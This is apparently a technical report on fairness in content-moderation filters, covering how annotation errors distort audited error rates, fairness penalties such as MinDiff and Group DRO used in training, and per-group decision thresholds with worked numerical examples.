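When two annotators disagree, one may have made a mistake, or both may have understood the post but disagree about what is harmful. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or a misunderstanding of the instructions, and treats all other variation as real differences in human judgement. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot replies. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. Collecting more labels doesn't necessarily settle such cases. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier research in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and disagreement persisted as more people gave ratings.

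*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) looks for signs of error in the HateXplain dataset. Three annotators labelled each of its roughly 20,000 posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half. In 43% of the disagreements in the test set, they were split only between "hateful" and "offensive". Annotators also highlighted the words that justified their choice, and in these cases most pairs who chose different labels highlighted much the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators read the post alike but draw the line in different places.

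Two annotators who highlight the same word can still disagree by mistake, for example when only one of them recognises a reclaimed slur as friendly. Muhumuza and colleagues also acknowledge that three labels per post are too few to separate different standards from noise. For many filters, the split between "hateful" and "offensive" makes no difference anyway, because if the policy is to remove both, the annotators agree on what should happen to the post.

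A more direct method is to ask annotators to explain their disagreements. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had annotators review 47 English Reddit comments. The annotators attributed their disagreement to error alone in 2% to 21% of comments, depending on the question. They often decided that their different answers were all correct, for example because one had named a president as the target and another had named the president's government. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but defensible readings. The annotators had already agreed that all 47 comments had a toxic implication, so the exercise provides little evidence about errors in judging whether a comment is toxic at all.

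In an audit, a label is wrong if it contradicts the platform's policy. If the policy permits reclaimed slurs, an annotator who labels a friendly use as harmful has made an error, even if they sincerely believe it is harmful. If the policy doesn't mention reclaimed slurs, there is no true label until the platform decides whether to allow them. Measured gaps may then reflect a choice of standard, which more careful annotation can't settle.

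### An example with two outcomes

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful, and the policy is clear enough to give every post a true label. Annotators label all of A's posts correctly. They also label all of B's harmful posts correctly, but mark 90 of B's 900 harmless posts as harmful. B therefore has 190 posts labelled harmful and 810 labelled harmless.

In Case 1, the mistakes have nothing to do with the filter's scores. The filter treats both groups equally, detecting 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flagging 5% of harmless ones. In Case 2, the filter has learned the annotators' mistake, perhaps because the same people labelled its training data. It flags 72 of the 90 mislabelled posts, and it treats all other posts as in Case 1. (The half posts in the table are averages.)

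| | A | B, Case 1: unrelated mistakes | B, Case 2: learned mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Mislabelled harmless posts flagged | none exist | 4.5 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Other harmless posts flagged | 45 of 900 | 40.5 of 810 | 40.5 of 810 |
| **Measured** detection rate | 80% | 84.5 of 190 = 44.5% | 152 of 190 = 80% |
| **Measured** false positive rate | 5% | 40.5 of 810 = 5% | 40.5 of 810 = 5% |
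| **True** detection rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **True** false positive rate | 5% | 45 of 900 = 5% | 112.5 of 900 = 12.5% |

In Case 1, the filter works equally well for both groups, but it seems to miss more than half of the harm in B's posts. Almost half of B's posts labelled harmful are actually harmless, and the filter correctly left nearly all of those alone. A team that used either repair to equalise the measured detection rates would be correcting a fault the filter doesn't have.

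In Case 2, the filter passes the audit because its measured rates are identical for the two groups, but it flags harmless posts from B two and a half times as often as harmless posts from the other group. The extra flags count as correct detections because the annotators also mislabelled those posts as harmful.

Which case is closer to the truth depends on why the annotators were wrong. Misclicks are unrelated to the text, so a filter can't easily learn to reproduce them. But if the annotators habitually read one dialect as hostile, a filter trained on labels from people with the same habit will probably learn it too. If the people who labelled the training data didn't share that habit, the result may look more like Case 1.

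Real filters can also apply a mistake learned from the labels more widely than Case 2 allows. Sap and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on the smaller set of tweets. Among tweets that annotators hadn't marked as offensive, it flagged 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white users. The classifier had apparently extended the link between dialect and offence to tweets that the annotators had let pass. An audit finds a gap in false positive rates here, but can still understate its size because it leaves out the harmless tweets that annotators had marked as offensive.

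### The general formula

Let D be the filter's true detection rate for a group and F its true false positive rate. Let a be the share of posts recorded as harmful that are really harmless, and b the share of posts recorded as harmless that are really harmful. If the mistakes are unrelated to the score among posts with the same true label, as in Case 1, then

$$\text{measured detection rate}=(1-a)\,D+a\,F$$

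$$\text{measured false positive rate}=b\,D+(1-b)\,F.$$

Each measured rate is an average of the two true rates, weighted by the shares of right and wrong labels. For group B, a is 90/190, or 47%, and b is 0. The measured detection rate is therefore 53% of 80% plus 47% of 5%, or 44.5%.

The annotators mislabelled only 10% of B's harmless posts, but 47% of B's "harmful" labels are wrong because B has far more harmless posts than harmful ones. The problem gets worse as harm gets rarer. If only 10 of B's 1,000 posts were harmful and annotators still mislabelled 10% of the harmless ones, 99 of the 109 "harmful" labels would be wrong, and the measured detection rate would fall to about 12%.

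Annotators can also create a gap even when they treat the groups the same. Suppose 10% of posts in one group and 20% in another are harmful, and annotators mislabel 10% of the harmless posts in each group as harmful. A filter that detects 80% of harmful posts in both groups would appear to detect 44.5% in the first and 58.6% in the second.

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, tested the effect of random label errors on real data. They left trained models unchanged and randomly flipped up to 30% of the test labels, at the same rate in every group. In every dataset, including one of online comments, the models' measured calibration changed more for the smallest group than for the largest. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples, which certainly makes measurements noisier, but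 the formula suggests that differences in base rate could also contribute.

The measured false positive rate changes less when labelling mistakes are unrelated to the score. Marking harmless posts as harmful doesn't change it, as Case 1 shows. Marking harmful posts as harmless raises it, but only slightly if harm is rare. If annotators had missed 30 of B's 100 harmful posts and made no other mistakes, B's measured false positive rate would have risen from 5% to 7.4%.

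The formula doesn't hold in Case 2, where the flagged posts and the mislabelled posts are largely the same. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, derive a formula for that situation. They assume that the filter's decisions depend on the true label only through the recorded one. Let e be the share of harmless posts that annotators mark as harmful, and m the share of harmful posts that they mark as harmless. Then

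$$F=e\times\text{measured detection rate}+(1-e)\times\text{measured false positive rate}$$

$$D=(1-m)\times\text{measured detection rate}+m\times\text{measured false positive rate}.$$

Here each true rate is a weighted average of the measured rates. For group B, e is 10%, so the true false positive rate is 10% of 80% plus 90% of 5%, or 12.5%.

Missed abuse works the same way. If annotators overlooked 30% of the harmful posts about a group and the filter learned to overlook them too, its measured detection and false-positive rates could still be 80% and 5%, while its true detection rate would be 57.5%. This could happen with anti-Black posts if many annotators hold racist beliefs.

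Wang and colleagues also show that when the measured rates are equal across two groups, the true gap in false positive rates is the difference between the measured detection and false positive rates, multiplied by the difference in e. In the example, that is 75 points times 10%, or 7.5 points. A filter that reproduces the recorded labels more accurately therefore has a larger true gap. With a measured detection rate of 95% and a measured false positive rate of 1%, the gap would be 9.4 points.

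### What a second look at the labels adds

You can't tell from the recorded labels and the filter's decisions alone which formula to use, or whether to use one at all. Each case's results could also arise with correct labels. Case 2's would appear if 190 of B's posts were harmful and the filter treated both groups equally, and Case 1's would appear if the filter really did miss more than half of the harm. The higher share of B's posts recorded as harmful (19%, compared with 10% for A) doesn't settle the question either, since real base rates often differ by that much.

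A larger test set labelled the same way makes the measured rates more precise but no more accurate. High agreement among annotators doesn't prove that the labels are accurate, since people who share a misreading will agree with each other.

Relabelling a sample of posts does help, if the reviewers know the policy, understand the group's language and can see enough context to judge. Suppose they re-examine 40 of B's posts that were recorded as harmful. In both cases they should find that about 19 are harmless. The team then checks what the filter did with those 19. It will have flagged about one in Case 1 and about 15 in Case 2.

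A team that knew only that 47% of the "harmful" labels were wrong would therefore still need to know how often the filter flags the mislabelled posts to work out how much of the gap comes from labelling error. Many filters will fall between the two cases. If the filter flagged 36 of the 90, the measured detection rate would be 61% and the true false positive rate 8.5%, so the audit would overstate how often the filter misses harmful posts and understate how often it flags harmless ones.

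The sample also has to include posts recorded as harmless, and posts the filter left up as well as those it flagged. Otherwise the team will miss harm that both the annotators and the filter overlooked. When the team calculates the corrected rates, it should weight each kind of post by how common it is in the full test set.

New labels can be wrong or disputed too, as the low agreement over reclaimed slurs suggests. When they are disputed, the team can calculate the rates under each reading of the policy. Suppose the second annotators in Case 2 agree that 45 of the 90 posts are harmless but can't agree on the other 45. Suppose also that the filter flags 80% of each set. If the disputed posts count as harmless, B's actual false positive rate is 12.5%. If they count as harmful, it is 8.9%. Both figures are well above A's 5%, so the filter treats B worse under either reading.

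## How does a fairness constraint work in training?

Suppose for now that the labels are right, so the measured gap between two groups is real. Standard training minimises the average loss, where the loss of a text measures how far its score is from its label. For a harmless text with score s, the usual loss is −ln(1 − s), which is about 0.1 for a score of 0.1 and 1.2 for a score of 0.7. For a harmful text it is −ln s. To limit the gap in false positive rates (FPR) between groups A and B during training, the team solves

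$$\min_{\theta}\ \text{average loss}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \left|\text{FPR}_A(\theta)-\text{FPR}_B(\theta)\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and ε is the largest gap the team will accept. Adding a second condition of the same form for detection rates gives approximate equalized odds.

### From counts to scores

At each step in training a neural network, the training program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the objective, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. A false positive rate can't guide these adjustments because it is based on a count, which changes only when a score crosses the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, lowering a harmless post's score from 0.70 to 0.69 is a small improvement, but the post still counts as a false positive, so the rate stays the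 same.

The usual solution is to use the scores themselves. The average score of a group's harmless posts changes whenever any one of the scores does. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, study a penalty of this kind in image classifiers, the squared difference between two groups' average scores. Their version covers all images, because they wanted equal shares of positive decisions. Restricted to harmless texts, it becomes a stand-in for the gap in false positive rates:

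$$\text{objective}=\text{average loss}+\lambda\,(\bar{s}_A-\bar{s}_B)^2$$

As before, λ is the weight of the penalty.

### A worked batch

Networks train on small batches of examples. The table shows an invented batch of eight posts, with a threshold of 0.5.

| | Posts that mention the group | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of harmless posts | 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 |
| Average of these scores | 0.40 | 0.15 |
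| False positive rate | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Score of the harmful post | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The average loss over the eight posts is 0.38. The penalty is (0.40 − 0.15)², or 0.0625. With λ = 2, the objective is 0.38 + 0.125, or about 0.51.

With λ = 2, training can reduce the penalty in two ways. Lowering any of the group's three harmless scores by 0.01 reduces the penalty term by about 0.0033 and also reduces the average loss. Raising any of the three harmless scores in the other column by 0.01 reduces the penalty term by the same amount but adds only 0.0013 to 0.0018 to the average loss. If the scores could move independently, training would therefore make the filter worse for the other posts. With λ = 0.5, raising one of those scores would reduce the penalty term by only 0.0008, less than it adds to the average loss, so all six harmless scores would fall, and the group's would fall faster.

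The penalty shrinks as the gap shrinks, whether the filter treats one group better or the other worse. A filter that gives every text the same score has no gap at all. Lohaus and colleagues found that their networks could become nearly constant classifiers when λ was too large.

There is also no formula for converting an acceptable gap into a value of λ. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* that λ can be any positive number, and that the loss and the penalty may be on different scales. Teams therefore have to try several values and measure the gap each one leaves.

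### MinDiff

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the penalty Google developed for a system that decides whether items break a product policy. The team grouped items by the demographics of their associated users. Few users had shared these details, so the team could use group data in training but not when the system was running. The penalty was the correlation between score and group among harmless items.

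With a simple linear model, items from one group of users, "Group 1", had a false positive rate 2.62 times that of other items. A small neural network reduced the ratio to 1.44 without any fairness penalty. Adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict the group and the main model is trained to prevent this, reduced it to 1.04. The correlation penalty did about as well (1.05) and made training more stable.

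For a second group, the penalty lowered the ratio to 1.11 but did not reduce the group's own false positive rate. The ratio must have fallen because the rate for everyone else rose, as in the worked batch with λ = 2. Beutel and colleagues call this unfortunate and want future work to improve accuracy for the group as well as close the gap.

A correlation penalty has another weakness. Suppose the harmless posts that mention a group score 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, and three other harmless posts all score 0.3. Both averages are 0.3, so the correlation is zero, but the filter flags one of the group's posts and none of the others. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, replaced the correlation with a measure that compares all the scores, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They named the general framework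 MinDiff. In simplified notation, the penalty is

$$\text{MMD}=\overline{k(a,a')}-2\,\overline{k(a,b)}+\overline{k(b,b')},\qquad k(s,s')=e^{-(s-s')^2/l^2}.$$

The function k is 1 for two identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first term averages k over all pairs of scores within group A, the last term does the same for group B, and the middle term uses pairs with one score from each group. If the two groups' scores are distributed in the same way, the terms cancel. With l = 0.1, the value Prost and colleagues used, the six scores above give a penalty of 1.53 out of a maximum of 2, even though the two groups have the same average.

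They compared the two penalties on the task of predicting from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The correlation penalty couldn't bring the gap in false positive rates between men and women below 2 percentage points, and at that level accuracy had dropped from about 85% to 65%. MMD brought the gap below 1 point with accuracy above 83%. In an unnamed Google product, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, with no loss of overall performance.

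In *Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness*, a Google demonstration, Misherghi and Greenspan (2020) used Borkan and colleagues' toxicity data to compare harmless comments that mention Jewish or Muslim people with harmless comments that mention only Christians. With λ = 1.5, the gap in false positive rates between the worst-treated group and the Christian comments fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.6. The penalty had shifted the scores, so they lowered the threshold from 0.45 to 0.40 to keep the overall false positive rate about the same.

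The demonstration reports only false positive rates, so it doesn't show whether the new model missed more of the abuse aimed at Jews and Muslims, which is the obvious risk of lowering the scores of comments that mention them. Misherghi and Greenspan present it as a minimal example and say that a real product would need more groups, more metrics and some tuning.

To reduce gaps in detection rates instead, a team applies the penalty to harmful texts. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes a version for equalized odds, which applies one penalty to harmless texts and another to harmful ones. With more than two groups, that version matches each group's scores to the overall distribution.

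Prost and Beutel (2020) report in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* that Google has used MinDiff to improve several classifiers that moderate content, but they give no error rates for them.

### Pairs of sentences

A related penalty works on pairs of texts that differ only in the group they mention. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) uses a version called counterfactual logit pairing, which adds λ times the difference between the model's outputs for the two texts to the training loss. This would directly reduce the difference between the model's outputs for "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" and for the same sentence about a Muslim.

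This penalty aims for equal treatment of similar texts, not equal error rates. A filter could score every pair identically and still have a higher false positive rate for one group, because real posts about different groups differ in more than one word. The penalty also can't help with disparities between groups of authors unless someone can rewrite a post as an author from another group would have written it.

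Some pairs of similar sentences shouldn't get the same score. Calling a film "so old" is harmless, for example, but calling it "so gay" is an insult. Dorner and colleagues generated pairs with word lists and language models, then asked crowdworkers which ones deserved equal treatment. The workers agreed that more than three quarters of the proposed pairs did.

### Equal accuracy across dialects

Gupta and colleagues aimed for equal accuracy instead. Accuracy is also based on counts, so their penalty, called GAP, is the squared difference between the two groups' losses, which are weighted so that toxic and harmless texts count equally. Equal losses don't guarantee equal accuracy, because the loss also depends on how confident the model is, but the two were close in their experiments.

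Their first test used the smaller of the two sets of tweets that Sap and colleagues had examined for dialect bias. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, for each estimated dialect.

| | African American English | Standard American English | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.5% | 90.4% | 5.9 points | 88.8% |
| GAP | 87.3% | 87.4% | 0.1 points | 87.3% |
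| Penalty on loss gaps within each label | 86.9% | 87.8% | 1.0 points | 87.6% |
| Adversarial training | 84.5% | 86.9% | 2.4 points | 86.3% |

GAP nearly closed the gap. About half of the change came from better results for African American English and half from worse results for standard English. Adversarial training did not change accuracy on African American English and narrowed the gap only by making the classifier worse on standard English. In a second test, on comments about men and women, GAP reduced the gap from 3.9 points to 0.3, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

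As expected, GAP does best on equal accuracy, the measure it was designed for. But equal accuracy is a weak standard for a harm filter because it allows a false positive rate of 100% for one group. In the tweet data, annotators had marked all but 302 of the 9,027 tweets in African American English as toxic. A filter could flag all 302 harmless tweets, miss about 10% of the toxic ones, and still be 87% accurate for the dialect. The unusually high share of toxic labels also suggests annotation bias, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge but don't try to correct.

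### Reductions

The penalties above nudge the model towards a smaller gap without setting a limit. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, devised a method that lets the team choose the limit ε directly. It turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training runs in which some mistakes cost more than others:

1. Train a classifier, with every mistake costing the same in the first round.
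2. Count how far each group's false positive and detection rates are from the overall rates.
3. Raise the cost of mistakes that widen a gap larger than ε, and lower the cost of those that narrow it.
4. Train a new classifier with the new costs, and repeat until further rounds would bring almost no improvement.

The second step uses real counts rather than a smooth substitute, because the counts only set the costs for the next round and the training program never has to compute their slope.

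The costs come from a multiplier for each constraint. After each round, the program updates a running total for constraint k and recalculates its multiplier:

$$\theta_k\leftarrow\theta_k+\eta\,(\text{gap}_k-\varepsilon),\qquad \lambda_k=B\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1+\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

The step size η sets how quickly the multipliers change, and B caps their sum. The exponential makes the multipliers of badly violated constraints grow fastest. For false positives, flagging a harmless post from group g then costs

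$$1+\frac{\lambda_g}{p_g}-\frac{\sum_h\lambda_h}{p},$$

where λ_g is now the group's net multiplier (positive if its false positive rate is too high), p_g is the share of all training texts that are harmless and belong to group g, and p is the share that are harmless in any group.

In this report's first worked example, the filter had 2,000 posts, of which 40% were harmless and mentioned the group and 46% were harmless and did not. If the group's multiplier is 0.1 and the other is 0, wrongly flagging a post that mentions the group has a weight of 1 + 0.25 − 0.12 = 1.13 in training. Wrongly flagging any other post has a weight of 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. Training the next classifier will therefore put slightly more emphasis on avoiding false positives for the group. If the multiplier rose above 0.86, the second weight would become negative, and the program would start training the classifier to flag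 harmless posts that don't mention the group. Like the penalties, this method can close a gap by making the filter worse on one set of posts.

Training produces one classifier per round, and the filter picks one at random for each decision. The same post could be flagged on Monday and allowed on Tuesday, which users would find hard to accept. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a grid of multiplier values and keeps a single classifier. This works for two groups, but with four groups and equalized odds the grid would need six dimensions, which they consider too much computation.

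Each group's rate has to be within ε of the overall rate, so two groups can differ by up to 2ε, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes. For new texts there is an additional margin of error, which is larger for groups with fewer examples.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on tables of data about people, using simple models that train quickly. The method repeats training many times, which would take far more computation with a large language model. Keeping the language model fixed and retraining only a simple classifier on its outputs is one way to avoid this. The original method also handles only yes-or-no decisions. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to several classes, which would suit a filter that must distinguish hate speech, threats and self-harm.

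### Reweighting by group frequency

A simpler method gives more weight to rare kinds of text. Surana sorted comments by the group they mention and by their label, and gave each comment the weight

$$w=\frac{N}{G\,n_g},$$

where N is the number of comments, G the number of categories and n_g the number of comments in that category. A cap of 50 stops a handful of rare comments from dominating the training.

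The same 2,000 invented posts fall into four categories. The weights are 2.5 for the 200 harmful posts that mention the group, 0.63 for the 800 harmless ones, 6.25 for the 80 other harmful posts and 0.54 for the 920 other harmless ones. Each category now has the same total weight, so harmful posts make up half the weight both among posts that mention the group and among posts that don't. A mention of the group is therefore no longer a clue that a post is harmful.

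Reweighting doesn't measure the filter's errors, so it doesn't enforce any kind of parity. The filter can still make more mistakes on categories that are harder to learn.

### Group-robust training

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, does respond to the model's results. Its objective is the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta),$$

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an efficient way to train for it. Each group has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. The program repeatedly updates them with

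$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

and then adjusts the model, giving each example its group's weight. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.3. With η = 0.001, the value Surana used, the first group's weight would rise to 65% after 1,000 updates and 95% after 5,000 if the losses didn't change. In practice, the extra weight brings the first group's loss down. If the second group becomes the worse off, the weight starts to shift back.

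This method protects the worst-off group but doesn't require parity. Once the highest loss can't fall further, the other groups' losses may be anywhere below it. Raising a better-off group's loss also doesn't improve the objective unless it helps the worst-off group, so a team that objects to narrowing gaps by harming better-off groups may prefer this method.

Large networks can learn their training examples perfectly, and then no group has a high loss for Group DRO to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop training early or limit the size of the model's parameters. On a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, Group DRO with early stopping reached 78% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 66% for standard training and 65% for reweighting by frequency. Average accuracy was 81% for both Group DRO and reweighting, and 83% for standard training.

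The results for toxicity are less encouraging. The table shows Surana's findings for comments that mention white people, using the ranking measures introduced earlier.

| | Standard training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC (low values warn of false positives) | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| BNSP AUC (low values warn of missed harm) | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Extra errors compared with comments that mention no group | 19.9 points | 21.7 points | 20.5 points |
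| Harmless comments that score above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

Both methods improved BPSN AUC for all eight groups and reduced BNSP AUC for every group with enough data to measure it. Subgroup AUC did not change, so the methods shifted each group's scores relative to other comments without making the classifier better at separating harmful from harmless comments within a group. The gap in errors at a threshold of 0.5 shrank for some groups, such as gay and lesbian people (from 16.5 points to 12.6 with reweighting and 13.7 with Group DRO), but reweighting widened it from 16.7 points to 22.8 for Black people.

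The last row of the table matters most for a website that removes high-scoring comments automatically. Almost no harmless comments in this group scored above 0.9 with standard training, but about one in ten did with either alternative. These figures come from only 276 comments, including harmful ones, but Surana saw the same pattern for comments about Muslims and about gay and lesbian people.

Group DRO also made the scores less reliable for everyone. Under standard training, sending the 30% of comments with the least certain scores to human reviewers would cut the error rate on the rest from 5.4% to 0.8%. Under Group DRO, doing the same would raise the error rate on the remaining comments.

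### What the methods need

All four families need group labels for at least some training texts. A MinDiff penalty can work with a small sample. TensorFlow's *MinDiff Requirements* reports good results with about 5,000 examples from the group and 5,000 from outside it. If the aim is to reduce false positives, all of these examples should be harmless. The finished filter runs without group labels, although Lohaus and colleagues found that networks trained with a fairness penalty learn to infer the group.

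The penalties also need enough examples from each group in every batch. Suppose the harmless posts in two groups have the same average score and a standard deviation of 0.2. With three posts from each group, the squared difference between the batch averages will be about 0.027 on average, just by chance. That is almost half of the penalty in the worked batch, even though the filter treats the two groups identically. With 100 posts from each group, it would average 0.0008.

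Random batches rarely contain that many. Only 83 of the 20,000 comments in Surana's test set mention Jewish people, so a batch of 256 similar comments would include about one. MinDiff solves this by drawing extra batches from each group being compared at every step and using them only to compute the penalty.

Changing the penalty weight, λ, means training the model again. Lohaus and colleagues trained twelve networks for each task to see how the gap and the accuracy changed with λ, and still found it hard to reach a very small gap. Gupta and colleagues avoid most of this retraining by training a second network that produces the classifier's parameters for any chosen balance between accuracy and fairness, so a team can compare the options before choosing one. In their experiments, however, the classifier's language model stayed fixed and only the final layer changed, so the approach would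 be harder to apply to a filter that needs to learn a dialect better.

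## How are thresholds set for each group?

Group thresholds leave the filter unchanged, so a team can use them with a filter it can't retrain, including a commercial service that returns a score. To choose them, the team needs each group's false positive rate and detection rate at every possible threshold, preferably measured on posts that weren't used to train the filter. Suppose again that the labels are right.

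### One curve for each group

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. At the highest threshold, the filter flags nothing and both rates are 0%. Lowering the threshold moves the filter up and to the right along the curve, until it flags everything and both rates are 100%. If the filter ranks posts well, the curve rises steeply at first, because the filter catches most harmful posts before it flags many harmless ones. Flagging posts at random would give a straight diagonal line.

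Each group has its own ROC curve, and the area under it is the group's subgroup AUC. The team looks for points directly above one another on the curves to equalise false positive rates, and points at the same height to equalise detection rates.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% for A, compared with 85% and 12% for B. Raising B's threshold to 0.65 lowers its detection rate to 76% and its false positive rate to 6%. The filter now wrongly flags 54 of B's harmless posts instead of 108, but misses 24 of its harmful posts instead of 15.

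The gap in false positive rates has shrunk from 7 percentage points to 1. B's detection rate was 5 points higher than A's and is now 4 points lower, so that gap has reversed but barely shrunk. The team could instead equalise detection rates by setting B's threshold somewhere between 0.5 and 0.65. If B's curve is roughly straight in that range, B's false positive rate would be about 8.7%, still well above A's.

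### Who gains and who loses within group B?

The new threshold affects only the 63 posts in B that score between 0.5 and 0.65. Of these, 54 are harmless and 9 are harmful.

If B is an author group, such as speakers of a dialect, the writers of the 54 harmless posts benefit. The people attacked in the other nine posts are worse off, and they may or may not belong to B. If B is a mentioned group, such as Muslims, the nine posts probably attack Muslims, so fewer posts about the group are wrongly removed but its members are less protected. A self-harm filter would miss nine people who needed help.

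Another 54 harmless posts score above 0.65, so the filter still flags them. The new threshold therefore doesn't help the people whose harmless posts got the most inaccurate scores.

The change avoids six wrongful flags for every extra harmful post the filter misses. A team that considers a miss more than six times as bad as a wrongful flag should conclude that the change has made the filter worse for B. That weighting seems reasonable for suicidal messages, but less so for mild insults.

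A post scoring 0.6 comes down if it belongs to A but stays up if it belongs to B. The complaint that this is unequal treatment is weak in this example, because the higher threshold corrects for B's scores being too high. If the scores were calibrated, more than half of B's posts between 0.5 and 0.65 would be harmful, but only 14% are. If the scores had been right, the higher threshold would have held B to a more lenient standard.

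### Equalized odds and coin flips

Exact equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the plot, but their curves may meet only at the two ends, where the filter flags nothing or everything. Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing a point that lies on or under both curves. If a group's curve passes above that point, the filter reaches the point by making some decisions about that group at random, which makes it worse for that group.

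In the example, the team could choose B's new point, 76% and 6%. The filter does better than that for A, so it has to get worse. It can do this by ignoring the scores of one in 15 of A's posts, picked at random, and flagging a fifth of those. A's rates then become

$$\text{false positive rate}=\tfrac{14}{15}\times5\%+\tfrac{1}{15}\times20\%=6\%$$

$$\text{detection rate}=\tfrac{14}{15}\times80\%+\tfrac{1}{15}\times20\%=76\%.$$

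| | A: harmless posts flagged | A: harmful posts missed | B: harmless posts flagged | B: harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 for both | 45 | 20 | 108 | 15 |
| B's threshold raised to 0.65 | 45 | 20 | 54 | 24 |
| Exact equalized odds | 54 | 24 | 54 | 24 |

The last step makes A worse off and does nothing for B. The user guide of Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, warns about this effect, which philosophers call levelling down. The guide's demonstration, which predicts whether hospital patients will be readmitted, is an extreme case. To equalise both rates across racial groups, the program ignores an Asian patient's score 45% of the time and instead predicts readmission at random, with a probability of 51%. Decisions are random most often for Asian patients because the model's curve is highest for them.

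Equalising only one of the two rates doesn't require this, because each group can stay on its own curve. At most, the program has to choose at random between two nearby thresholds to make the rates match exactly. When Fairlearn equalises detection rates between men and women on the hospital data, it predicts readmission for all women who score above 0.110 and, at random, for 37% of those who score between 0.096 and 0.110.

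Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of exact equality using about 300,000 American credit scores. A lender with a single threshold for all races would make 99.3% of the maximum profit. This fell to 92.8% if people who would repay had the same chance of a loan in every group, and to 80.2% under equalized odds. They explain that equalized odds forces the lender to classify every group as poorly as the one that is hardest to classify.

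*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) collects three objections to random decisions. They waste information the decision-maker already has. They are unfair within the group, because chance determines who is affected, and those people aren't necessarily borderline cases. And no group prefers the result to the original classifier, since one group is worse off and the other is no better off. Hardt and colleagues' argument from incentives partly answers the last objection, because whoever runs the filter now has a reason to improve it for the group that is hardest to classify. But until that happens, some of the harm falls on A's users.

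Randomizing decisions is easier to justify if a team must have exact equality. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a small example in which a classifier must give positive decisions to the same share of each of two groups. The only fixed rules that comply accept everyone or reject everyone, and both are wrong half the time, while a random rule that complies is wrong three eighths of the time. In an experiment in *Attainability and Optimality* (2022), a random classifier violated equalized odds by 0.03 and a fixed one of similar accuracy by 0.34, on a scale where the original model's violation was 1.0.

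Random decisions look capricious if people get only one, and people can exploit them if they get several (Nachum and Jiang, 2019, *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*). On a website, a user could keep reposting an abusive message until the filter let it through. The website could prevent this by computing the random result from the post's text, so that identical posts always get the same decision, but changing one comma might then change the decision.

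Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, study the general problem of turning a random classifier into a fixed one. They show that an earlier method reproduces the random classifier's overall behaviour well but is almost as bad as possible at treating similar cases alike. Drawing one random threshold and using it for every case treats similar cases much more consistently but reproduces the overall behaviour less accurately.

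### Human review instead of coin flips

A website with human moderators can use two thresholds for each group. The filter flags posts above the upper threshold, leaves up posts below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) prove in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that if scores are calibrated within each group, some choice of these thresholds equalises two measures across groups for posts not sent to review: precision and the share of posts left up that are harmless. A more complicated rule for sending posts to review can equalise false positive rates and detection rates as well.

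This seems to avoid the impossibility results of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues only because it leaves out the cases sent for review. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that the process as a whole can't equalise all these measures. Their more complicated rule also sends some cases to review even when the classifier is fairly confident, which takes up moderators' time.

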